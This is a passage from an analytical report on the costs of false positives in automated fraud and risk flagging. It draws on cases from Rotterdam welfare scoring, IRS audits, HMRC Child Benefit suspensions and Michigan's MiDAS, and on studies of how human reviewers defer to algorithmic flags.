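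In the model, a system counts as unreliable once it is almost certain to flag at least one innocent person, which is a very strict standard. A rate of 226 in a million is far below the 1% in the worked example, and a system with that rate could be useful if it caught enough real offenders. The paper does not model how many it would catch. It also assumes at first that indicators are independent, but in real data people who match one indicator often match related ones, which tends to make it more common for someone to match many indicators by coincidence.

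In the model, a difference in exposure can also produce a much larger difference in false alerts. Pollanen imagines two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each, where anyone who matches at least three of 100 indicators is flagged. The chance of matching each indicator is 0.5% in the first neighbourhood and 2% in the second, which the authorities watch more closely. The first has about 1,400 false alerts and the second about 32,300, or 23 times as many for four times the exposure.

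Raising the threshold to six would leave about one false alert in the first neighbourhood and about 1,660 in the second. Both would have far fewer false alerts than before, but the ratio between them would grow to more than 1,000. If an agency reported only this ratio, a large improvement would look like a failure. Reporting only the total would hide that nearly all the remaining false alerts are in the second neighbourhood.

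Pollanen tried the idea on a public dataset of US census records. At a threshold of eight matches, a group making up 2% of the people accounted for 17% of the false alerts, while the group with the lowest exposure had none. This supports the prediction that a higher threshold concentrates false alerts on the most exposed group, but it is an illustration and does not measure how any working surveillance system behaves.

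### Who Rotterdam's model flagged

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to score the fraud risk of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, about half of which found that someone had broken the rules. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), WIRED and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data, which let them change a person's details and see how that affected the score.

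They started with the profile of a typical 30-year-old man, whom the model ranked 16,815th out of 30,000. Anyone with a rank number higher than about 27,000 was at risk of investigation. They then changed the profile step by step into that of a struggling single mother.

| Change | Places moved towards investigation |
|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 4,542 |
| Two children | 2,134 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 |
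| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 |

These changes moved the imaginary person to 28,717th. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, so the same changes could move someone with other traits by a different amount. Being a migrant who spoke Arabic but not Dutch, sharing a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood and having a caseworker who doubted one's job prospects also raised the score. The model took account of whether caseworkers had written remarks but not what they wrote, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

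Youth raised scores more than any other trait. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when about 880 would have matched their share of recipients. Even if the city had picked those 52 at random, an estimated offending rate of 50% would have had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. But the city had chosen its past investigations through a mix of random selection, tips and checks on particular groups. The data also labelled honest mistakes as fraud, so the model could learn to associate poor Dutch with dishonesty when the mistakes came from a confusing form.

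WIRED found that people who had not met the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be in the high-risk group as those who had, and parents were a little more than twice as likely as people without children. These figures include everyone flagged, whether or not they had broken the rules. Rotterdam refused to release what investigators had found in each group, so outsiders could not calculate a false positive rate for mothers or migrants. The city's own evaluation suggested that the model did little better than chance at predicting who had broken the rules, so more rule-breaking among mothers and migrants probably does not explain their higher scores.

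The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes what the city's investigations involved. Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of about 60, was investigated in 2021 because of her score. She had to explain a €150 birthday gift from her brother. Investigators found no wrongdoing but took more than five months to close the case. Another woman, Imane, brought printed bank statements to an interview a few weeks after abdominal surgery. Investigators told her she had brought the wrong ones and pressed her to log in to her bank account in front of them. When she refused, they suspended her benefits until she sent the right statements two days later. WIRED describes a case in which investigators searched a mother's home, went through her laundry and counted the toothbrushes.

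Not all of this can be attributed to the model. Rotterdam investigated up to 6,000 people a year, and the model selected only about 1,000 of them. Ceelie's case clearly can be attributed to it, but the reports do not establish that a flag led to the home search. The city's director of income said staff always assessed the people the model flagged and made the final decision about their benefits. After suspending the model, the city began choosing people for investigation at random, so the same kind of scrutiny continued without flags.

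### Why US tax audits fell unevenly

The journalists in Rotterdam could see each person's recorded traits, but the IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. They used about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for 2014, and developed a method that turns imperfect guesses about race into a range for the true difference in audit rates. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The overall audit rate was only 0.54%, and the gap between the two groups was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points.

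Much of the racial gap in audit rates came from people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers through the tax system. The IRS audits these claimants more often than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. This explains only part of the gap, because the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. The difference also remained when the researchers compared people who had understated their tax by similar amounts. That comparison comes closer to measuring undeserved scrutiny than the overall audit rate does.

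To find the cause, the researchers used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate what different ways of choosing claimants would have found. The IRS's main audit model for these claimants looks for overclaimed credits. In the simulations, selecting claimants on that basis led to higher audit rates for Black claimants than for others, while selecting them to find the largest total amounts of unpaid tax led to lower rates.

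The goals differ because the claimants who owed the most often hid business income and were disproportionately not Black. Only part of what they owed came from overclaimed credits, so a model designed to detect those credits ranked these claimants too low. Returns from Black claimants seemed more likely to break the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim, which shows up directly as an overclaimed credit. This did not explain the whole gap, and the researchers also found suggestive evidence that data on matters such as custody predicted overclaiming better for some groups than for others.

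Switching to total unpaid tax while auditing the same number of claimants would uncover more money, but each audit would cost more because business income is harder to check. In an earlier version of the paper, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) also found that selecting audits to minimise the "no-change rate", the share of audits that find nothing to correct, tended to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers. An agency can therefore reduce its share of fruitless audits while placing more of the burden on one group.

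### When fair measures conflict

An agency that wants to treat groups equally could aim for the same false positive rate in each, so that innocent people face the same risk of being flagged, or for the same precision, so that a flag is equally likely to be justified in each group. If real cases are more common in one group than another, it usually cannot do both. The table shows a detector that catches 80% of real cases and flags 5% of innocent people in each of two groups.

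| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real cases | 1,000 | 200 |
| Real cases flagged | 800 | 160 |
| Innocent people flagged | 450 | 490 |
| Precision | 64% | 25% |

Innocent people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but three-quarters of the flags in group B are false, compared with about a third in group A. To raise group B's precision to 64% while still catching 160 real cases, the agency could flag no more than 90 innocent people in that group. This would lower group B's false positive rate to 0.9%, and innocent people in group A would then be more than five times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

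The conflict follows from the formula for precision. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the precision, the formula can be rearranged to *f* = *d* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*. If *d* and *p* are the same in both groups, *f* must be higher where *b* is higher. The agency could equalise both *f* and *p* by letting *d* differ, but in this example it would have to catch only about 15% of real cases in group A and 80% in group B. The conflict would disappear only if the base rates were equal or the detector raised no false flags.

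The false positive rate, like Bambauer's hassle rate, measures the burden on innocent people. Reviewers can use precision to decide how much weight to give a flag. An agency should publish both measures for each group, along with the numbers of people used to calculate them.

Differences in base rates also need separate evidence. A group that makes up 2% of the population will have only about 100 members in a random sample of 5,000, too few to measure a rare wrong. The definition of the wrong can also reverse the comparison. Among the American claimants, Black taxpayers had larger overclaimed credits on average, while the people who understated their total tax the most were disproportionately not Black. An agency that cites different base rates to defend unequal flagging should therefore explain which wrong it measured and whether it used a random sample.

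### Signs that a count has gone wrong

A count of people flagged without cause may be wrong if the records don't show why the agency examined each case. Under the DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026), councils are supposed to review almost every remaining standard housing benefit claim from people of pension age, in whatever order they choose. They must record each review as a "High Risk Score" referral, even if they found the case some other way. Under the same guidance, they may not use that code for work unconnected with the risk data, because that would corrupt the DWP's figures. Anyone who calculates the score's precision from these records will partly be measuring the councils' judgement.

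Councils may benefit from reporting more hits, because the DWP considers how many reviews lead to a change when it judges a council's performance, and it can take back some of the council's funding if that performance does not improve. This is a reason to have someone else recheck a sample of the results, though it does not show that councils exaggerate them. A sample should also be rechecked if precision rises suddenly with no change to the model, since staff may have started to record honest mistakes or unanswered letters as confirmed cases.

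The numbers of confirmed, cleared and unresolved cases must also add up to the number of flags. If a report lists no unresolved cases, they have probably been counted as confirmed or cleared.

A count that is never revised after publication is also suspect, because appeals can take years. In 2018, Rotterdam accused a man called Oran of fraud over a loan from a relative and withheld €6,000 from his benefits. A 2019 tally would have listed him as a confirmed fraud, but he cleared his name in June 2021, after two court appeals, and the city refunded the money. Rotterdam had investigated him as part of a check on single men, not because of his score, but the same delay can affect a flagged case.

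## Pricing the scrutiny of people who are cleared

Clearing someone does not give back the time they spent responding to the flag or undo the worry it caused. Their loss is the difference between what happened to them and what would have happened without the flag. If an agency would have asked a claimant for the same bank statements at the next routine review, the flag only brought some of the work forward, so the claimant lost less time than the hours recorded in the file.

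No single method measures the whole loss, so an agency has to combine several.

| Loss | How to measure it | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Survey soon after the case closes; records of calls and forms | Forgotten hours; everything done away from the agency |
| Fees | Receipts; survey | Small costs that nobody writes down |
| Delayed or frozen money | Payment records | What the person went without in the meantime |
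| Intrusion | List of what staff asked for and read | How much the person minded |
| Distress | Survey of cleared and unflagged people | People too upset or too busy to answer |
| Later behaviour | Comparison with similar unflagged people | The reason for the change |

Surveys can also miss people who were audited but say they weren't. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of Americans known to have had a tax audit. Most of those audited in person remembered it, but most of those audited by mail said they had not been audited. A survey about "your audit" would therefore have recorded no hours for many of the people audited by mail. It would be better to ask about the letter and what the person did when it arrived.

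### California's stopped unemployment payments

In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department hired a contractor to check nearly 10 million pandemic unemployment claims for signs of fraud. The contractor flagged 1.1 million, and the department stopped payment on all of them without warning the claimants. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's fiscal adviser, reports that claimants then had to prove their identity through a new verification service or lose their claims. About 600,000 claims proved legitimate, so at least 55% of the flags were false. The department's own count, given in the California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department*, is slightly higher, at more than 1.2 million claimants asked to verify their identity.

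The other 500,000 claims were not necessarily fraudulent. The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that many workers had used up their benefits, so had little reason to reply to the department, while others may have given up after failing to get their documents through. The department counted people who did not confirm their identity as fraudulent when it estimated $1.3 billion of fraud in the regular state programme. The Office thinks the true figure could be as low as $100 million.

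The legitimate claimants went several weeks without payment, and the average benefit was about $330 a week. If the gap lasted four weeks and each claimant was due a payment every week, the department withheld about $790 million from people entitled to it. They lost less than that if they eventually received the money. A common way to price a delay is to calculate the cost of borrowing the same sum. Each claimant was missing $1,320 for an average of about two weeks, and borrowing that much for that long at 30% annual interest would cost about $15.

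Fifteen dollars is too little for a month without income. The method assumes that the person can borrow, which an unemployed worker whose payments have stopped often can't. Someone who misses the rent instead may face late fees or eviction, which being paid in full a month later does not undo. Payment records show the length and size of the gap but reveal little about the hardship. The department could have measured hardship by asking cleared claimants about missed rent, debts and skipped meals, and putting the same questions to claimants whose payments had continued. Without the second group, it would have blamed the flag for hardship that was common among unemployed people at the time.

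The Office argues that the department could have given claimants 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped payment. Most legitimate claimants would then have lost an hour or two instead of several weeks' income. If all 500,000 unconfirmed claims had been fraudulent and drawing the average benefit, the extra month would have cost the state about $700 million. The real figure would have been lower, since some of those claims were legitimate and others had run out.

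### The UK's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, but some don't tell HMRC they have left. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these parents by using airline passenger records from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

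In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants and picked out those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then checked payroll records and dropped anyone who was still working in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people while it investigated, and found 61% of them ineligible.

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, the experienced staff were unavailable. Managers thought the payroll check was too difficult for temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process. The period covered by the travel data also grew from one year to five, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Some had booked a flight and never taken it. Others had flown out and come home by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border, and the data did not show those return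 journeys.

HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave the latest count in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. By late July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of these claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, and about 100 cases were still open. In Northern Ireland, 744 (90%) of the 826 people whose payments it had suspended were eligible.

Press figures for the number of eligible people differ widely. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, gave more than 8,000, which leaves out 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after finally checking the payroll records. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* gave more than 17,000, which is higher than any total in HMRC's monthly figures. The official count may be slightly too high, because HMRC began accepting confirmation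 by telephone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of proof.

HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants. Those who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with 73 questions. HMRC could ask for evidence such as passports, birth certificates, payslips, three months of bank statements, and letters from an employer, a school and a doctor. It handled more than 22,500 calls about the scheme, nearly one for each person it had suspended.

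HMRC could not tell the auditors how long eligible people waited on average, but its other figures suggest roughly six or seven weeks. The average suspension began around 7 October 2025, based on weekly totals, and the average clearance came in the second half of November, based on monthly totals. This estimate assumes that HMRC suspended eligible and ineligible people at about the same time. Some waited far longer. HMRC had yet to clear about 1,600 of the 14,400 at its December count and about 700 at its February count, although it had first refused some of these people and later reversed its decision.

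The average family on Child Benefit has 1.7 children and would receive about £39.50 a week at 2026-27 rates. Over seven weeks, HMRC would have withheld about £277 from each eligible family, or £4 million in total. It later paid the arrears in full.

By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each, or 22 pence per person if spread over everyone it had cleared. HMRC cited the low level of complaints and compensation as evidence about claimants' experience, but it paid only people who could show financial loss or distress, and most payments resulted from complaints. The total therefore depends heavily on how many people knew they could complain and had the energy to do so.

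Within two to four weeks of seeing the problem, HMRC had brought back a simpler payroll check, apologised and given people more time to reply. It relaunched the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check at the start, and now gives claimants a month to respond before it suspends anything. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 cases to close under the new process involved ineligible claimants. That share may well rise, because ineligible cases took longest to close in the first rollout. He also expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million the government first estimated.

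### Frozen cards and closed accounts

Banks can cut people off from money they already have. In September 2020, California's unemployment department told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 debit cards over fraud concerns. The department paid benefits onto these cards, so a freeze could block access to last month's payment as well as stop the next one. The department had no plan for unfreezing the cards of people whose claims were legitimate.

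The harm from a refused card payment depends on whether the customer can pay another way. Someone with a second card loses a minute and suffers some embarrassment, while someone without one may have to go without a prescription or a tank of petrol. A bank can count the customers who confirm by text that the payment was genuine, but not those who ignored the message and paid another way.

A closed account is more serious, since wages, rent and bills may all pass through it. Mistaken closures are also harder to count. British and American law restricts what a bank may tell a customer about a report of suspected money laundering, and a bank can close an account without establishing whether its suspicion was right. Nobody then clears the customer, so the number of closed accounts does not show how many customers were innocent. As a result, there is much less evidence on this kind of flag than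 on benefits flags. A bank could still record how many days each customer went without an account and how many wage or rent payments failed, whatever the reason for the closure.

### What taxpayers declare after an audit clears them

Scrutiny may also change how people behave for years afterwards. Tax audits provide the best evidence, because tax authorities have records on the same people before and after an audit, and on people they never audited.

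Gemmell and Ratto (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Taxpayer Audits*, compared randomly audited British taxpayers with others who were not audited. Those found compliant complied less afterwards, while those found non-compliant complied more. In a talk on the study, Gemmell said that some taxpayers' responses were clearest once the auditor had reached a verdict, which suggests that they were reacting to the result as well as to the audit.

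Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, point out a weakness in this comparison. Taxpayers were chosen for audit at random, but those the audit cleared were not a random group. They may already have differed from the unaudited taxpayers, and their declarations might have fallen even without an audit.

Their own study covers 2,453 self-employed Americans whose 2007 tax returns the IRS audited and 6,922 whom it did not audit. For each audited person, they looked for unaudited people with a similar risk score, income and profit margin, treating audited people who turned out to owe more tax separately from those who did not. They compared how reported income changed in each group over the same years, which removes any fixed difference between the groups.

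| Result of the audit | Reported income after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Owed more tax | 64% higher | 44% higher |
| Owed nothing more | 15% lower | 21% lower |

Each percentage is relative to the matched taxpayers. The estimates for cleared taxpayers are imprecise, with a margin of error around the 15% that runs from about 1% to 30%. The matching also solves only part of the original problem. Nobody knows which unaudited taxpayers an audit would have cleared, so the comparison group for cleared taxpayers probably includes some people who were hiding income.

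The drop has several possible explanations. Some cleared taxpayers may have hidden income that the auditor missed and concluded that they could safely hide more. Others may have believed that the IRS would not audit the same person twice in a row. Beer and colleagues also suggest that an audit people see as disproportionate may weaken their trust and willingness to pay. Or the taxpayer's business may really have earned less, perhaps because the audit took up so much of the owner's time.

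Whether the audit harmed the taxpayer depends on which of these explanations is right. Suppose a taxpayer earned $40,000 before the audit and reports 15% less a year later, a drop of $6,000. At a tax rate of 25%, the government collects $1,500 less either way. If the income really fell, the taxpayer is also $4,500 worse off after tax, and the audit may have harmed them badly. If the taxpayer hid the $6,000, they are $1,500 better off and only the government loses money.

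Other studies have found mixed results. Random audits in Norway improved compliance for five years among people who had broken the rules, with no visible change among those who had not. Beer and colleagues studied the question again in 2025, using data on about 380,000 self-employed Americans, including nearly 14,000 whom the IRS audited by mail over their 2014 returns. Reported tax fell by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second when a mail audit began before the person had filed the next year's return, but rose by 26% when the audit began later. Face-to-face audits raised reported tax regardless of when they began. The researchers ruled out differences in the issues that the audits targeted as the cause, but could not explain the pattern. Their results combine cleared taxpayers with those who owed more, so they don't directly test the 15% figure.

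The average effect of an audit on later tax payments can hide a drop among people who had reported correctly. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) used more than 53,000 random UK audits and found that about one taxpayer in three had underreported. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Who does and doesn’t pay taxes* puts the average gain from changed behaviour after a random audit at £1,230 over at least five years, on top of £830 from the audit itself. A large rise among the third who had underreported could produce that average even if the other two-thirds declared a little less.

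Because of this disagreement, an agency should not put a 15% change in behaviour into its main estimate. It could enter zero and show separately how much the total would change if the 2019 result applied. That result may not carry over to benefits, where a cleared person is more likely to react by not claiming again than by declaring less income.

### Costs that fall on hospitals

Scrutiny can also impose costs on organisations. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, hires private contractors to audit hospital admissions and reclaim payment for unnecessary ones. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) compares the money these audits saved the government with the costs they imposed on hospitals, and examines how they affected patients.

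According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, Shi compared neighbouring hospitals whose contractors differed in strictness, so that local conditions would not distort the result. Shi also compared patients whose visits were more or less likely to be audited because of arbitrary features of the audit rules. Every dollar spent on monitoring saved Medicare between $24 and $29. About 90% of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, and the rest came from reclaimed payments.

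If hospitals turned away patients who needed to be admitted, the savings would overstate the benefit. Shi found no harm to patients who were turned away because of the audits. Admissions fell most for stays of up to two days, which Medicare considered the most likely to be unnecessary.

The audits also raised hospitals' administrative costs, at least in the short term, and led them to buy software to check whether admissions met the rules. *The Costs and Benefits of Monitoring Providers*, an early draft of the study (Shi 2021), estimated these compliance costs at $173 for every $1,000 Medicare saved. A later version estimated that Medicare saved $24 to $29 for each dollar it spent on monitoring, or spent $34 to $42 for every $1,000 saved. Hospitals therefore spent four to five times as much as the government. This ratio is approximate because the figures come from different versions of the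 study, but counting only Medicare's spending would clearly miss most of the cost.

The $173 covers everything hospitals did in response to the audits, including work on admissions that really were unnecessary and software that may remain useful for years, so it is not the price of a cleared case. A later supplement, *MVPF Appendix* (Shi 2024), combines the effects in one ratio, which compares the total value that hospitals and patients gain or lose with the money that returns to the government. An agency could calculate the same ratio for its flags if it knew how much a cleared case costs the person flagged.

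### The price of one cleared case

The example here is a parent of two whose Child Benefit HMRC suspends for seven weeks and then restores in full. The parent completes the long form, collects the documents and calls HMRC once. The benefit rates below are the official ones for 2026-27. The other figures are assumptions that a survey could replace.

| Loss | Assumption | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 hours at £12.50, roughly the minimum wage | £62.50 |
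| Fees | £20 for a doctor's letter, £5 for copies and postage | £25.00 |
| Delayed money | £44.95 a week for 7 weeks, on average 3.5 weeks late, at 40% interest a year | £8.47 |
| Knock-on charges | 1 in 5 chance of a £40 charge for a missed payment | £8.00 |
| Later behaviour | No change | £0.00 |
| Total | | £103.97 |

The total depends most on the number of hours. If the parent needed ten hours instead of five, it would rise to about £166, while doubling the interest rate would add only £8. An agency with money for one survey should therefore ask people how long the process took them. It should also apply the same hourly rate to everyone, because valuing each person's time at their own wage would make it appear cheaper to investigate the poor.

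The cost would be lower for someone whose payments HMRC restored after the payroll check. If that person spent an hour and a half on the letter and a call, paid no fees and waited five weeks, the same method gives a cost of about £31. If all 5,327 of these people lost £31 each and the other 9,100 or so cleared claimants lost £104 each, the total would be about £1.1 million.

HMRC puts the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million, so cleared claimants lost about 2 pence for every pound saved. Distress and intrusion would have to be valued at about £4,100 per cleared person for the losses to equal the savings. On these figures, the scheme looks easily worthwhile compared with doing nothing. But HMRC already held the payroll records that cleared 5,327 people. If it had checked those records first, as it did in the pilot, it could have kept almost all of the savings without suspending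 those claimants. Suspending them therefore achieved very little and did not justify a loss of even £31 each.

HMRC compared its targeted checks with regularly asking every family to confirm its eligibility. If such a form took ten minutes, 6.9 million families would spend 1.15 million hours on it each time. At five hours each, the 14,400 cleared claimants spent 72,000 hours. Targeted checks therefore save a great deal of time overall, though they concentrate the burden on a few people. The time saved is a reason to target checks, but it does not justify stopping payments before asking any questions.

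### Losses without a reliable price

The £104 leaves out distress and intrusion, which were the worst part for some people. Claimants told reporters that trying to prove they lived in the UK was stressful, and some found the demands for evidence intrusive. Rotterdam's investigators intruded on a mother by counting the toothbrushes in her home, though the search itself may have cost her no money.

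Economists can price the experience of being investigated and then cleared by asking people what they would pay to avoid it, but the answers depend on income. A parent with £20 to spare cannot offer £500 to avoid an investigation, however frightening it is, so this method would put a lower price on poor people's distress. Asking how much compensation people would want avoids that limit but tends to produce much larger sums, so the choice of question could determine the result. Court awards and compensation payments are no better a guide, since they cover only people who complained and could prove their case.

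An agency can instead report these losses next to the price, without converting them to money. For intrusion, it can report how many cleared people had to hand over bank statements or medical records, and how many had investigators in their homes. For distress, it can ask cleared and unflagged people the same few questions about sleep and anxiety, and publish the difference in their answers. It should also report how many people waited more than a month, because a long gap in income does more damage than several short ones of the same total length.

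The most severe cases need a separate entry because an average can hide them. If one of the 14,400 cleared families had lost its home because of the suspension, at a cost of £10,000, the average cost per cleared family would have risen by only 69 pence.

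## Estimating how often a flag ends in a wrong decision

Reviewers sometimes confirm a system's flag against an innocent person, who may then lose a benefit, a job or a bank account, and may have to repay money that was rightly theirs. How often this happens depends on how accurate reviewers are and on whether they judge cases for themselves.

### A formula for wrong decisions

A reviewer can wrongly confirm a false flag by deferring to it, or by examining the case and making a mistake. Suppose reviewers defer to a share *d* of false flags, examine the rest, and wrongly confirm a share *e* of those they examine. The chance that a false flag ends in a wrong decision is then *d* + (1 − *d*)*e*. The table applies this formula to the 9,990 false flags in the worked example.

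| Deference (*d*) | Reviewers' own errors (*e*) | Chance of a wrong decision | Innocent people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 10% | 1% | 10.9% | 1,089 |
| 10% | 20% | 28% | 2,797 |
| 50% | 1% | 50.5% | 5,045 |

With *d* at 10% and *e* at 1%, deference causes more than nine in ten of the wrong decisions. Training reviewers to make half as many mistakes would lower the total only from 10.9% to 10.5%, while halving deference would lower it to 6%. If *e* is 20%, the reviewers' own mistakes cause more wrong decisions than deference does.

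In practice, a reviewer may read the file but give the flag too much weight. The formula still works if *d* means the share of cases that reviewers confirm because of the flag, out of the innocent cases they would have cleared without it. If reviewers wrongly confirm a share *w* of false flags when they know about the flag, and a share *e* of the same cases when they don't, then *d* = (*w* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

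### Face recognition and the reviewer's own errors

Face recognition is well suited to measuring *e* because researchers can know for certain whether two photographs show the same person. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 volunteers who had no training in comparing faces. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people and selected pairs that an algorithm had wrongly scored as a match. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person.

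The false matches came from three security settings. The loosest wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people, and the strictest between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest setting and 21% of those from the strictest. A strict setting lets through only the closest lookalikes, which people also find hardest to tell apart.

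How often volunteers accepted false matches also depended on the algorithm. The paper's accuracy and bias scores imply that, at the strictest setting, volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth. All four were about equally accurate on their own, so an agency could not have predicted this difference from the algorithms' test results.

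A strict setting still leads to far fewer wrong decisions. In a million comparisons of different people, an algorithm that wrongly matches 1 pair in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these error rates would accept about 90 of them. If the algorithm wrongly matched 1 pair in 100,000, it would produce 10 false matches, and the reviewers would accept about 2. The agency would be wrong to assume that reviewers catch the same share of false flags after it tightens the setting.

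The volunteers did not see the algorithm's verdict, so the 21% doesn't include errors caused by deferring to it. If *d* were 10%, the chance of a wrong decision would rise to about 29%. But the researchers chose the closest lookalikes available at each setting, and trained examiners would probably do better. The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches, so reviewers like these would miss many real cases.

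### Security analysts and the "safe" verdict

In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article on a Russian security site, Antipov (2026) reported that when an AI had labelled attacks "safe", analysts missed three times as many as analysts who worked without its help. The claim probably comes from a Microsoft trial with very similar figures, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In that trial, 167 professional analysts each judged which of 25 emails were malicious. One group saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's AI agent. A second saw the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know that an AI was involved, and a control group saw them in random order.

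The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Each analyst's queue contained one harmless email labelled malicious and one attack labelled safe.

| Email and the AI's verdict | Analysts' response | Saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, labelled malicious | Confirmed | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, labelled safe | Cleared | 86% | 65% |
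| Harmless, labelled malicious | Wrongly confirmed | 54% | 48% |
| Attack, labelled safe | Missed | 46% | 17% |

By the formula, analysts deferred to about 35% of the false "safe" verdicts but only about 12% of the false "malicious" ones. The 12% could easily be due to chance, since the difference between 54% and 48% is small for groups of about 50 people. The analysts had some reason to treat the two verdicts differently. Bono had told them that 95% of safe verdicts were right but only 80% of malicious ones. Their pay also depended partly on a score that gave four points for identifying an attack and one for clearing a harmless email.

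The control group in this trial, working unaided, condemned 48% of the planted harmless emails, so many false flags would have ended in wrong decisions even without deference. In a task this hard, giving reviewers better evidence would protect more innocent people than making them more independent of the flag.

Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it judges safe without showing them to analysts, who usually agree with it. But analysts who saw the "safe" label still caught 54% of the mislabelled attacks, and they would catch none if the agent closed those emails automatically. The argument for automatic closing therefore depends on the time it saves.

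Acting on "malicious" verdicts without review has a similar trade-off. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated a system that cuts off a user or device as soon as a model's confidence in an attack reaches 80%. The system did this 16 times a day, twice to innocent parties, such as an engineer working on an incident. Sending every alert to a person would have stopped 32 of the 73 attacks, compared with 17 under automation, because the model closed some real attacks as harmless. But people would have had to do 76 reviews a day instead of six, and the median time to stop an attack would have been 29 minutes instead of nine.

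### Reviewers who corrected the machine

Staff at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls the county should investigate. Since 2016 a risk tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, and it labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory" investigations. Staff need a supervisor's approval to override that label. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study whether staff noticed.

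Staff sent 66% of all "mandatory" cases for investigation, but only 57% of those mislabeled "mandatory". They also noticed scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate.

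A mistaken label means only that the correct score was below the cut-off, and some of those children may still have been in danger, so the 57% is not a rate of wrong decisions. The study does show that reviewers can detect scoring errors under real working conditions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. The staff had heard the call and could look up the original records, which the fault had not affected. They had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a case without it. Staff who join later may be less able to do that.

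But independence does not guarantee better decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence that police follow incorrect advice from algorithms even when nothing obliges them to. It also cites evidence that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants and detain too many people. An agency that encourages reviewers to disagree with the flag may lower *d* and raise *e*.

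### Michigan: reviewers who used the software's rules

MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system, followed fixed rules. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how a case moved from a flag to a fraud finding and then to debt collection.

The software flagged anyone whose employer reported wages for a quarter in which the person had claimed benefits. If the employer did not say which weeks the person had worked, the software spread the wages evenly over all 13 weeks of the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in every week of the claim.

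MiDAS then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. One of the multiple-choice answers was "I needed the money". Anyone who chose it received a fraud finding, even if they had denied giving false information on purpose. So did anyone who failed to reply within 10 or 14 days, depending on how they received their post. The software could look back six years, so many questionnaires went to people who had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to check their account.

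Agency staff could make the fraud finding instead of the software, but they used the same decision rules. A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which they saw as too harsh on claimants. By automating, the agency removed some of the independent judgement that might have caught the errors.

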